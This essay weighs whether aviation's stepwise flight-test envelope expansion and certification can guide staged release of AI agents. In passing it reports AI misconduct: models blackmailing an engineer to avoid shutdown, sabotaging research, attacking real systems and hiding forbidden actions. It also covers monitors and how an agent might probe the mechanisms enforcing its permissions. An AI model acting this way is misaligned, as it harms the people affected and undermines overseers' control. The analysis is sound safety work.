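# Flight-Test Envelope Expansion and Experimental Certificates as a Model for Staged AI Deployment

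## From first flight to passenger service, and the claim about AI

Flight testing is the stage of aircraft development in which specially trained crews fly prototypes and measure how they behave. For an airliner, it begins after engineers have worked with calculations, wind tunnels and ground rigs. A crew makes a short first flight, and over the following months test crews go faster, higher and heavier in planned steps. The regulator then joins for a formal set of tests and approves the design if the results are satisfactory. Proving flights without ordinary passengers follow before an airline sells tickets. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The FAA says certifying a new type takes five to nine years. EASA's *From idea to the sky*, a guide for lay readers, gives five to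 seven years for a large aircraft.

Some people who work on AI safety would like to borrow this method. They think developers could give AI systems more freedom to act, and open them to more users, through the same kind of planned steps. O'Connor (2023), a former US Air Force flight test engineer, draws the comparison in *The Right Stuff for AI*. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the aviation method works in detail and who has the power to halt it.

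### Before the first flight

Engineers predict an aircraft's lift, drag and stability with computational fluid dynamics, which divides the surrounding air into a mesh of small cells and solves the equations of airflow across them. Button, a journalist writing in *Aerospace America* in about 2022, reports that a calculation for a whole aeroplane in cruise took two to four hours on 500 processor cores, with a mesh of 150 million cells. The predictions are good in cruise, when air follows the wing smoothly. They are much worse near the stall, where the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flow breaks away and lift collapses. Two standard methods can differ there by 10 to 15 per cent in their predictions of maximum lift, on which the minimum take-off speed depends. The calculations are therefore least reliable at the edges of what the aircraft can do, where a test crew would most like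 to rely on them. Wind tunnels fill part of the gap. Fehrm (2023), in *Bjorn’s Corner*, a series on airliner development, credits low-speed tunnel work with making stall tests less risky than they used to be.

Manufacturers also test the aircraft's structure on the ground. Engineers express the load on a wing as a load factor, the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, in units of g. In level flight lift equals weight, so the load factor is 1 g. In a banked turn only part of the lift points upwards, so the wings must produce more lift to hold altitude. At a bank angle φ the load factor is 1/cos φ, or 2 g at 60 degrees. In Button's example of a typical requirement, the wings must stay intact at 2.5 g plus a safety margin, which raises the load to 3.75 g. The manufacturer puts an airframe in a rig, pulls the wings upwards with cables to that load, and keeps pulling until they snap. Airbus'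 *Flight test and certification campaign* describes gentler versions of such tests as preparation for the first flight: engineers bend the wings, work the control surfaces while the wings are bent, and pressurise the fuselage. Fatigue tests repeat the loads of ordinary flights thousands of times, and for the A350 they ran to three times its design lifetime.

Laboratory rigs and simulators test the fuel system, the flight controls and the cabin, and this work continues after flying begins. Airbus planned to run laboratory and simulator tests throughout the flight campaign for its A321XLR, a long-range version of an existing airliner (Airbus, 2022).

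The manufacturer runs all of this and decides when the aircraft is ready to fly, but the regulator is already involved. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists testing as the fifth of seven phases. By then the FAA has decided which rules the design must meet and has evaluated the manufacturer's plans for showing that it does. Where the existing rules do not fit, the regulator writes new ones, as EASA did for a fuel tank that Airbus built into the fuselage of the A321XLR. A civil prototype also needs an experimental certificate from the regulator before it can fly.

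### First flight and the widening of the envelope

The crew begins by driving the aircraft along the ground, slowly and then fast. The first flight is often just a take-off, a brief circuit of the airfield and a landing. O'Connor explains that it is this simple because testers start in the "heart of the envelope", where they have the most confidence in the design and in their models of it.

The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes, loads and configurations (such as flap position and whether the landing gear is down) within which a crew may fly the aircraft. Its limits are mostly physical. An aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly and may break under the pressure of the air if it flies too fast, and at great height the air is too thin to hold it up. Designers aim for a certain envelope from the start, but on the day of the first flight the test team has cleared only a small region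 of it. Envelope expansion is the part of flight testing in which the team widens that region in planned steps. A test point is one planned combination of speed, altitude, load and manoeuvre. The team orders the test points from best understood to least, so that each result informs the decision to fly the next. Flight testers call this build-up.

Extensive instrumentation supports those decisions. The two most heavily equipped A321XLR prototypes carried more than 1,000 sensors, according to Airbus (2022), and "flight-envelope opening" was among the first jobs the lead aircraft completed after its maiden flight in June 2022.

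Fehrm calls clearing the envelope the riskiest part of the campaign and puts flutter first among its hazards. Flutter is a vibration of the structure that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy an aircraft in seconds. A vibrating wing bends and twists, and each twist changes the lift on it. At low speed the air absorbs the vibration's energy, but as speed rises, the changing lift can synchronize with the bending and push the wing further on each cycle. Engineers track the damping, which is how fast a vibration dies away, and flutter begins when the damping falls to zero. They calculate the flutter speed in advance, but a NASA research summary in Tech Briefs describes the flight tests as very dangerous because such predictions are often unreliable.

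Test crews have faced other dangers besides flutter. Early jet airliners in high-speed tests sometimes pitched into a steepening dive that the pilot could not stop by pulling back. A prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a British jet with its tailplane on top of the fin, entered a stall in which the wing's wake blanketed the tail, and the crew died. In April 2011, during a test of take-off with one engine at idle, a wing of a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled just after lift-off, and all four people aboard were killed. When Button wrote eleven years later, that was still the most recent fatal accident anywhere during certification tests of an airliner or corporate jet. This is a good record, but it doesn't show how much stepwise testing contributed and how much came from better wind-tunnel data and simulation.

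During these months, the manufacturer's engineers choose the test points and the crew decides in flight whether to continue. Fehrm estimates that a reasonably trouble-free project spends about a year on this. A redesign can add several years.

### From the regulator's tests to the first passengers

Once the manufacturer believes its aircraft meets the rules, it asks the regulator to join the testing. In the United States, the FAA then issues a type inspection authorization, its permission to begin the flight tests that count towards approval of the design. Pilots and engineers from both sides fly together. *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online text of the rules, gives the manufacturer's test pilot formal power to halt these tests. If the pilot is unable or unwilling to fly one of them, the manufacturer must stop the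 official tests until it shows that it has corrected the problem.

In Fehrm's account, the certification flights take most of another year, and the last months go largely to documents. For the first engine version of the A321XLR, Airbus (2024) counted about 1,450 flight test hours in more than 510 flights, and more than 700 documents for EASA. EASA gives lower figures of 900 hours and more than 500 documents, but it also counts over 400 joint meetings of technical experts, which Airbus leaves out. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout. EASA's *Aircraft certification* lists analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests as ways to meet it, and the agency's experts look harder where they see more risk. The FAA delegates some of the checking to qualified people inside the companies, under its oversight.

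Three kinds of certificate mark how far an aircraft has come:

- An experimental certificate lets an individual aircraft without an approved design fly for stated purposes under restrictions. eCFR's *§ 21.191 Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* includes research and flights to show compliance among those purposes.
- A provisional type certificate is a temporary approval, for 12 or 24 months, of a design that has not finished the process. eCFR's *§ 91.317 Provisionally certificated civil aircraft* restricts those aboard, in general, to people with a proper interest in the operation, and the operator must tell them about the aircraft's status.
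- A type certificate is the regulator's approval of the design itself, and it normally has no end date. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

Passenger service does not begin as soon as an aircraft receives its type certificate. Manufacturers rehearse airline service while certification is still under way. For the A321XLR, Airbus (2023) planned about 15 flights over ten days, totaling about 100 flying hours, on routes like those its customers would fly and without shutting down the aircraft's systems. US airlines must also do their own testing. For a type new to airline service, eCFR's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* requires at least 100 hours of proving flights in addition to the certification tests. These flights cannot carry ordinary passengers, but they can carry cargo if the FAA approves. The FAA can reduce the total hours if the flights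 go well, but at least ten hours must still be flown at night.

After that, the airline decides when to start selling seats on the aircraft. The manufacturer must keep reporting dangerous failures to the regulator and proposing remedies.

### AI models, agents and staged release

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a written request or an image, into an output. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over a great many examples until the outputs score well on some measure. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A developer may therefore keep the weights on its own machines and offer access over the internet, or publish them for others to download.

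An agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. Usually, an ordinary program gives the model a goal. The model then produces a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, and the program runs it and returns the result. These steps repeat until the model signals that the job is finished. Autonomy is how much an agent may do, and for how long, without a person's approval. A programmer might approve each command a coding agent runs, let it edit a private copy of the software for an hour, or let it work overnight and install its changes in a live service.

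These settings are hard to rank on a single scale. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in software, robotics and laboratories, compares a system that plans novel experiments but needs a person to move the samples with one that runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol. It rejects any single "autonomy level" and recommends that researchers report separately who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions and which limits are enforced outside the model.

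Staged release means expanding access to an AI model or loosening its restrictions in stages. A developer might begin with its own staff, then add outside testers under contract and a few selected customers, and then open the model to the public. The developer can expand access and autonomy separately. For example, a thousand people might use a model that only answers questions while ten test the same model as an agent.

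### The claim as an argument

Proposals of this kind are already quite specific. For AI that acts on physical equipment, the 2026 review recommends tests on recorded or simulated data first, then trials on real hardware with inert materials and conservative limits. These are followed by bounded procedures under expert supervision, with stopping rules fixed in advance, and then by tests with deliberately introduced faults. The review recommends longer unattended runs only after all these stages. Other proposals draw on the end of the aviation sequence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical form of certification for AI, cites aerospace as a field with verifiable numerical safety thresholds and finds no equivalent in AI regulation.

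The general claim is that developers can widen an AI system's autonomy and access safely by the method that takes an aircraft from first flight to passenger service. Laid out as an argument, it needs six premises:

1. A few measurable variables describe the operating conditions, and behaviour at one point is a guide to behaviour at neighbouring points.
2. Testers can make the steps small, put them in order and stop after any of them.
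3. Warning comes before harm.
4. Until the evidence is in, only a few informed people are exposed.
5. Final permission rests on evidence that an independent authority has judged.
6. What the testers tested is what people go on to use.

The premises are a reconstruction, since O'Connor recommends defining an envelope for AI but does not set out his case in this form. A weaker set might be enough to defend staged release, but each premise has a role in aviation. Small steps protect a crew only if a good result at one speed makes a good result at a slightly higher speed likely, and if trouble appears while there is still time to slow down. Keeping passengers off test flights limits the number of deaths when a prediction fails anyway, as it did for the Gulfstream. The regulator's judgement, and the match between the prototype and the aircraft passengers board, matter most once passenger service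 begins, because passengers have taken no part in the testing and cannot check it themselves.

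## The operating envelope, and whether an AI system has one

Testing in steps requires a range of conditions that testers can move through gradually. For an aircraft, that range is the flight envelope, and engineers can graph much of it before the first flight. Premise 1 is that AI systems have something comparable, with few variables and similar behaviour at neighbouring points. We can judge that premise by comparison with the flight envelope.

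### The speed and load diagram

The structural part of the envelope is a graph of airspeed (V) against load factor (n), called the V-n diagram. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.333 Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002) requires an airliner to meet the strength requirements at every combination of the two on or inside the diagram's boundary, so a manufacturer can't comply by showing only that the wings hold at a few typical speeds.

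The stall sets the left-hand boundary. The most lift a wing can produce rises with the square of the airspeed. If an aircraft stalls at speed Vs in level flight, where the load factor is 1 g, then the highest load factor it can reach at a greater speed V is:

n = (V / Vs)²

Suppose the aircraft stalls at 100 knots and has a limit load of 2.5 g. Limit load is the highest load that designers expect in service, and the structure must carry it without lasting damage. Substituting 2.5 for n and solving for V gives 100 × √2.5, or about 158 knots, which is the lowest speed at which the wing can produce the limit load. Below that speed the wing stalls before reaching the limit load, but above it the wing can exceed that load, so the pilot (or the flight control software) must limit how hard the aircraft pulls up.

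| Speed (knots) | Highest load factor the wing can produce | Result of pulling as hard as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 g | Stall in level flight |
| 120 | 1.44 g | Stall, well below limit load |
| 158 | 2.5 g | Stall and limit load together |
| 194 | 3.75 g | Ultimate load |
| 200 | 4 g | More than the structure must withstand |

Ultimate load is 1.5 times limit load, or 3.75 g here, the load in Button's wing-test example. The structure may bend permanently at that load but must not break. The extra 50% is a reserve, so the diagram's upper limit stays at 2.5 g from 158 knots upwards.

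eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* uses the same formula to set a floor under the design manoeuvring speed, and the manufacturer must work it out for each weight and altitude it considers. Weight matters because a lighter aircraft needs less lift to stay up. At 81 per cent of its original weight, the example aircraft would stall at 90 knots and could reach 2.5 g at 142.

The right-hand boundary is the design dive speed, the highest speed in the structural diagram. Airline pilots have a lower limit, the maximum operating speed. EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* and its accompanying rules define this as a speed that pilots may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise or descent, unless a higher speed is permitted for flight tests or pilot training.

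The gap between design cruising speed and dive speed exists because aircraft sometimes speed up by accident. The simplest way to meet the US rule is to keep the design cruising speed at or below 80 per cent of the dive speed, so an aircraft designed to cruise at 320 knots would need a dive speed of at least 400. A manufacturer may choose a smaller gap if it covers the worse of two cases. In one, a disturbance tips a cruising aircraft into a descent, and it flies for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one before the pilot pulls up at 1.5 g. The other combines gusts, jet streams and cold fronts with instrument errors and small differences between airframes. The maximum operating speed may not exceed the design cruising speed, so the whole gap lies outside normal airline use. Test crews fly in the gap to find out what would happen if an airline crew strayed into it.

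The full envelope has more than two dimensions. EASA also requires limits on weight, centre of gravity, altitude, outside temperature, engine settings and a few other variables. Where a speed limit depends on several of these, the manufacturer must set a limit for each critical combination.

Even at or below the manoeuvring speed, where the wing will stall before it reaches limit load, a pilot can endanger the structure by making several large control inputs in one axis, or full inputs in more than one axis at once. In 2010 the FAA amended its standards to correct the misunderstanding that no movement of the controls can break the aircraft at these speeds. The V-n diagram leaves out the order in which things happen, and this omission matters more for an AI agent, which may take hundreds of actions in a row.

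### Why one result is a guide to the next

Aircraft testers can manage with a few variables because they already know from physics which details they can ignore. The air around a wing contains an enormous number of molecules, but the forces on the wing depend on averages such as density and speed. Engineers can combine those two into equivalent airspeed, which is the speed at sea level that would produce the same pressure from the oncoming air. The US design rules use equivalent airspeed throughout.

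Known physical laws also relate the variables. Aerodynamic pressure rises with the square of speed, so a step from 300 to 310 knots raises it by about 7 per cent. Engineers can calculate this increase before the flight and compare it with what they measure.

An aircraft's behaviour also mostly changes smoothly. As a jet nears the speed of sound, shock waves form, move backwards over the wing and can make the controls unpredictable, but AOPA, an American pilots' association, says these effects "do not turn on suddenly". Exceeding the operating limit by a few hundredths of the speed of sound reduces the margin only a little. Stalls and flutter can be much more abrupt, and test crews need separate warning signs for flutter.

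Suppose a test leaves a margin m before trouble begins, and each extra knot uses up at most k of that margin. A step of h knots is then safe if k × h is less than m. The crew gets m from the test but has to get k from theory, wind tunnels and the trend across earlier points. Without some idea of k, a run of good results is much weaker evidence about the next speed. For an AI system, Premise 1 therefore requires both a list of settings and some reason to think that small changes in those settings cause only limited changes in behaviour.

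### Two proposals for an AI envelope

In December 2023, O'Connor drew on the history of military flight testing to argue that AI developers should adopt standards that take the human operator into account, test on realistic tasks, and widen the conditions of use systematically. His envelope for AI would limit both where people use a system and how the system may behave there. Developers could build limiters into the software to enforce these limits, or at least alert operators when the system crosses one. They would keep retesting the limits as the system and its surroundings changed.

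Several of O'Connor's caveats bear on premise 1. He accepts that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and that it may move if the system keeps learning. The same input can produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see, so a system may misbehave well inside its limits. He leaves open whether this difficulty comes from the nature of AI, a lack of good instruments or a lack of experience. He takes some comfort from medicine, where testing has produced useful knowledge of the human body despite its complexity.

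The example of medicine does little to support premise 1. Doctors raise the dose of a new drug in steps, but much of their confidence comes from trials on large samples of patients. These trials can show that a drug works even if no one can predict one patient's response from that of a similar patient.

O'Connor also notes that software companies are culturally more tolerant of risk than flight testers, partly because fixing a program takes less time than fixing a physical prototype and partly because software failures had rarely killed anyone when he wrote.

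In June 2026, Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, gave the idea a formal definition for agents that work inside companies. Their "agent operational envelope" has five parts:

- the actions the agent may take
- the subject areas in which it may reason
- safety conditions that must hold in every run
- the regulations that constrain its decisions
- its level of autonomy.

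They illustrate it with an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial firm. The agent may flag a suspicious transaction, file two kinds of report or pass a case to a person. It may not approve a loan or execute a trade. It must never tell customers that it has reported their suspicious activity, and it must check a person's identity before opening an account's records. The agent is at L2, the third of four levels of autonomy, so it acts alone within its bounds and asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. An L0 agent only makes suggestions, an L1 agent proposes a plan for a person to approve, and an L3 agent acts alone and reports afterwards. A run stays within the envelope only if every step meets all the conditions.

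Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. They present this as a design rule and do not derive it from evidence about how agents behave. In their implementation, an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios is approved and gets a certificate recording the approval. An agent that passes between 80 and 95 per cent needs human review, and one that passes fewer is blocked.

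Tuan and Sanyal's definition is precise, but their envelope covers what a company has authorised an agent to do, whereas a flight envelope covers the conditions in which calculation and tests have shown an aircraft to be safe. They derive the limits from job roles and regulations, so an agent can stay within them and still be unreliable.

Their envelope also has no measure of distance. Filing a report and executing a trade are separate items on a list, with no defined distance between them. A developer can rank some lists, because an agent with four permissions has less freedom than one with the same four and a fifth. But that ranking gives no step size, so the k of the inequality has nothing to apply to.

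Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study shows how hard it is to cover such an envelope with tests. They used AI models to generate 1,800 scenarios by four methods and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. The best method covered 48 per cent of the requirements on average, short of the framework's required 95 per cent. They also planted 25 faults in agents, and the test suites caught an average of 40 to 57 per cent of them when the agents ran, depending on the method.

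One reported case, from a Vietnamese bank, is a small test of premise 1. An agent checking new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule for converting names had dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. This was an ordinary software fault, so it tells us little about AI models in particular. But names with and without accents look like neighbouring cases to a person, and the 27 correct results gave no warning of the two misses.

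### Which variables could serve as axes

Developers could choose axes that are easier to measure, such as task length, number of users and stakes. They can measure task length in minutes of unattended work or in steps between approvals. They can quantify stakes by setting limits, such as how much money an agent may spend in a day or how many records it may change.

Permissions and tools are less convenient because they expand in uneven steps, some of them large. Letting an agent read one folder is a small addition, but letting it run any program it writes is a very large one, since a program can do almost anything the computer's own restrictions allow. The two changes may look equally small on a settings page.

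These axes are still useful because a developer can vary one while holding the other four fixed. It can also test an agent with longer tasks or larger budgets than it plans to allow after release, much as an aircraft is tested above its maximum operating speed, up to its dive speed. Combinations matter too, because the safe limit on one axis may depend on another, just as an aircraft's speed limit can depend on its weight and altitude. A longer task may be harmless for an agent that only reads but risky for one that can send messages.

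But the axes leave out most of what decides how an agent behaves. An aircraft at a given speed, load, weight and altitude is in much the same condition over France as over Brazil. Of two agents with the same tools, the same budget and an hour to work, one may be handling a tax return and the other a patient's records, so the content of the task is also part of the operating conditions. A model that reads text as a series of pieces, each one of 100,000 possibilities, could receive 10^100 different messages only 20 pieces long. Air also has countless molecules, but a few averages, such as density and speed, let flight testers ignore the individual molecules. Nobody has found equivalent averages that would let testers ignore the rest of a message.

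### How behaviour changes between similar tasks

Even without a theory, premise 1 might hold in practice if models behave alike on tasks that seem alike. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

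The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related versions of the questions, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4 per cent. Yet in every group of questions, each of the five could produce a correct answer at least once in four tries, so their lower scores reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

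Some of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each independent try has only an 89 per cent chance of succeeding four times in a row. The fall therefore doesn't prove that models treat similar questions in very different ways, but it does show that one success is a poor guarantee of the next, even on a nearly identical task. This matters for an agent that works for hours, because it has to succeed many times in a row.

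Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model from a panel had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The questions also involved no tools and no long tasks, so the results bear on agents only indirectly.

How easy people find a task is an unreliable guide to whether a model can do it safely. Kelly and colleagues point out that models which contribute to advanced mathematics can fail at counting mugs. Flight-test crews start in the region they understand best, but a developer that gave an agent simple jobs first and difficult ones later would be ordering them by how hard people find them, so the first jobs might not be the safest.

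Research on training gives more evidence about similarity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes acted very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's failures largely to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. That training had worked well enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it failed to carry over when the model became an agent. Good behaviour at one setting of the tools axis had been a bad guide to behaviour at another.

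Kutasov and colleagues then tried to repair the behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas much like those of the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, although these looked quite unlike the test.

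The model that learned from advice also did better in a broader, automated audit of its behaviour. Training on cases similar to the test had improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. For a tester this is worse than an ordinary failure, because the result at that test point no longer indicates how the model will behave elsewhere.

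In one test, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though its tools, permissions and task were the same. Developers would be unlikely to include the AI's name in an operating envelope. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was reverting to what it had learned from fiction about AI. If they are right, how far a new situation is from the tested ones depends on how the model represents them, and testers cannot measure that directly.

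Other evidence is mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models could still adopt different values in new situations, so knowing what behaviour a developer has trained into a model is not enough to predict how it will act elsewhere.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report a more encouraging result. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So trained behaviour can carry over well beyond the conditions it was developed in. However, researchers already had good tests for these failures, and a developer expanding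 an agent's autonomy has to worry about failures that nobody has yet described.

Writing from inside Anthropic in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training meant to shape Claude's character "often generalizes poorly", changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies the internal workings of models, and he lists better understanding of unwanted behaviour among its priorities.

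On this evidence, premise 1 fails as a general claim about AI behaviour. Similar tasks often produce similar behaviour; otherwise the models would be useless. But the inequality requires testers to know in advance which similarities matter, and they can't yet do that.

### Users who look for the weak point

Turbulence does not depend on where a particular wing is weak, so a dangerous combination of conditions that is rare in the atmosphere will also be rare for the aircraft. Engineers can therefore treat gusts as a matter of probability, and the US rule on the speed margin allows this.

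Users are different because they learn and talk to each other. Some look for inputs that make a model fail, and they can publish what they find. Thousands of people may then try the same input, so a failure that was one in a million among ordinary requests can become common within a day. Kelly and colleagues began their work by collecting failures that users had shared on social media. Google DeepMind launched the finished exam with a public contest, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail.

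Developers can search too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a programme, with hundreds of participants, that pays outsiders to find ways around its models' safeguards. The company then built an automated system for the same purpose. In October, Anthropic judged that the system had met the company's goal of matching or beating what all the participants together could find against its safeguards on biological weapons.

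This is a sensible response, but it differs from envelope expansion. A test crew moves outwards from conditions it understands and tries to avoid failure, while a searcher looks for failures directly, wherever they may be. Searching is tolerable when the failure is a forbidden answer on a test machine, but an agent with access to real accounts would need more protection before anyone searched for its failures.

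### Bounding permissions when behaviour is unpredictable

Defenders of the aviation model have a good reply, which is to limit what the agent can do instead of trying to predict its behaviour. An agent without access to the trading system can't execute a trade, whatever a user types and however poorly its training generalises. The restriction holds for every possible message, so nobody has to test them all. Tuan and Sanyal propose adding a monitor that checks each action against the safety conditions during a run and can pause the agent, reverse the action or call a person.

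Aviation has a close parallel in some airliners, whose flight control software stops the aircraft from going too fast. An FAA working group has reviewed the conditions under which manufacturers of such aircraft may design the structure for a lower dive speed. One condition is that the pilot can't override the software. The group also proposed requiring manufacturers that rely on this protection to show what happens when it fails.

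The reply works best where the harm would require an action that the agent doesn't need for its job, and much less well where the useful action and the harmful action are the same. The agent that checks customers against a sanctions list must be able to clear a customer, and the damage at the Vietnamese bank would have come from clearing the wrong one. A cap on how many customers it may clear in a day would limit that damage but wouldn't make any single decision more reliable.

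The limits can also fail. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems, and others in which they tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Permissions restrict an agent only if the mechanism enforcing them works, and an agent skilled at finding software flaws can search that mechanism for weaknesses, which air pressure never does to a flight control computer.

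### The aircraft's envelope and the software's

The X-62A shows how much a well-enforced boundary can make possible. It is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test control systems. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning software fly it. By September 2023 the software was fighting a mock dogfight against a human pilot.

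According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, this was acceptable because a separate safety system monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The school had proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the AI flights. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the experimental software "completely unproven", but he rated every test as low risk, no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

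Gray could say this because the aircraft and the software have separate envelopes. The aircraft's envelope covers quantities such as speed and load, and decades of F-16 flying had established it before the AI was added. The software's envelope would be the range of situations in which it makes good decisions. Nobody needed to know that range to keep the aircraft intact, because the safety system protected the aircraft from the software without testing the software's judgement.

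Developers can copy this arrangement when they also have a known safe region, sensors that show when the agent is nearing its edge, and a safe state to return to. A coding agent that works on a private copy of a program comes close, because the programmer can delete the copy if the agent breaks something. An agent that gives medical advice has no such protection, because no instrument shows when a conversation is approaching bad advice, and nobody can withdraw the advice once a patient has acted on it.

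The limits on the X-62A also left open the harder question of how an AI system will behave in conditions missing from its training. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an assessment for the US Department of the Air Force, says that AI models in service will certainly meet such conditions and behave in unexpected ways. It concludes that the Air Force's established test methods, which had worked well for most weapons over 70 years, were not designed for AI systems. It recommends continuous testing and retraining after a system enters service.

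In July 2026 DARPA and the Air Force began flights that test the software more directly, under a programme called AIR. In the first, a test pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in a modified F-16, handed control to the AI software and later took it back to land. Aerospace America reports that the programme's manager, James Valpiani, contrasts this with the earlier work on the X-62A, where the software had perfect information and used simulations instead of live sensors. The AIR software has to use the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet, and knows no more than a human pilot would.

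The planned steps expand the software's envelope. The AI pilots begin with dogfighting and move on to one-against-one engagements at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. They then fly two against two, which requires coordinating with another aircraft, and finally four against four. At some point they will also face electronic warfare, in which an opponent tries to jam or deceive their sensors. These steps vary the number of aircraft, the distance between them and the quality of the information, and hardly involve speed or load. Only distance can be increased in steps as small as a test crew could want.

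Valpiani compares the sequence to the training of human pilots, who may need one or two years to become proficient at four against four. That makes it a reasonable order to try, but it is based on what people find difficult. Given the coffee mug example, AIR's testers have reason to repeat some of the easy exercises after the software has passed the hard ones.

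## Moving from one test point to the next

After each exercise in the AIR programme, someone has to decide whether to go on to the next. Flight testers make that decision by a set procedure. Premise 2 is that AI developers could follow a similar one, with small steps taken in order and the option to stop after any of them.

### The build-up loop

Before a flight, engineers predict what the instruments will show at each test point. They also write down which readings count as a pass and which mean the crew must stop. The crew flies the point, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction. The team then clears the next point, repeats the last one or stops testing until it can explain the difference.

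Comparing measurements with predictions matters even when the aircraft is inside its limits. Suppose that at 200 knots the air pushes on an open landing-gear door with 63 per cent of the force the door can take. The force should rise with the square of the speed, so engineers predict about 76 per cent at 220 knots and 91 per cent at 240. If the crew measures 88 per cent at 220 knots, the door can still take the force, but the force has risen by 25 points instead of 13. Another rise of the same size would take it to 113 per cent at 240 knots. A team that checked only whether the door had survived would go on to 240 knots and might lose the door.

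The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) advises teams to stop when results do not match their predictions. The committee, drawn from three professional societies, wrote the guidance after the Gulfstream crash of 2011. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), had recommended it after finding that Gulfstream's procedures failed to establish "control gates" for key decisions. A control gate is a planned pause in which specialists finish analysing earlier results before anyone flies a test that depends on them. Unlike the safety meeting that follows a surprise, it takes place even when testing seems to be going well.

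The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval* describes how one European manufacturer runs such reviews. After each flight that opens a new part of the envelope, a group of five people, including two from the air force's test centre, studies the data. If they are satisfied, they recommend the next step to the director of flight test, who approves it. The group doesn't review flights inside the region already cleared unless something unexpected happens.

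The team also has to work out in advance what could go wrong. For flights that count towards certification, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021) requires testers to identify each test's hazards, estimate how likely and severe they are, and plan precautions and emergency procedures. It lists build-up as a precaution that makes a hazard less likely. A spin parachute, which helps a spinning aircraft recover, makes the hazard less severe.

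The project's own pilot or engineer may approve the risk plan for a low-risk test. A medium-risk test needs the signature of a safety officer, or of another test pilot or engineer who did not help write the plan, and a high-risk test needs a manager's. The level of approval depends on the risk before precautions, so a team can't avoid a senior signature by adding precautions to the plan. The FAA can also halt the tests if it thinks they are unsafe.

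### In the air

The crew takes the plan into the cockpit as a set of test cards with step-by-step instructions. *Test Run Flow*, a guide to planning tests, divides each run into phases such as set-up, the test itself and recovery, with criteria for entering and leaving each phase. The card should include recovery because even a successful manoeuvre can leave the aircraft pointing steeply at the ground.

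NASA (2026) describes a typical day at its Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, where a crew was testing a model wing mounted under an F-15 fighter. Pilots, engineers and mechanics met at 6 a.m. to review the goals and the weather, and the aircraft took off at 7.30. Engineers in the control room followed the same test cards as the pilot and watched the readings, while a test conductor passed on the tasks one at a time. The flight took about an hour. The team then met to discuss it and downloaded the full data for analysis.

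A chase aircraft often flies alongside, and its crew can see a fluid leak or a loose panel that no sensor on the test aircraft would detect.

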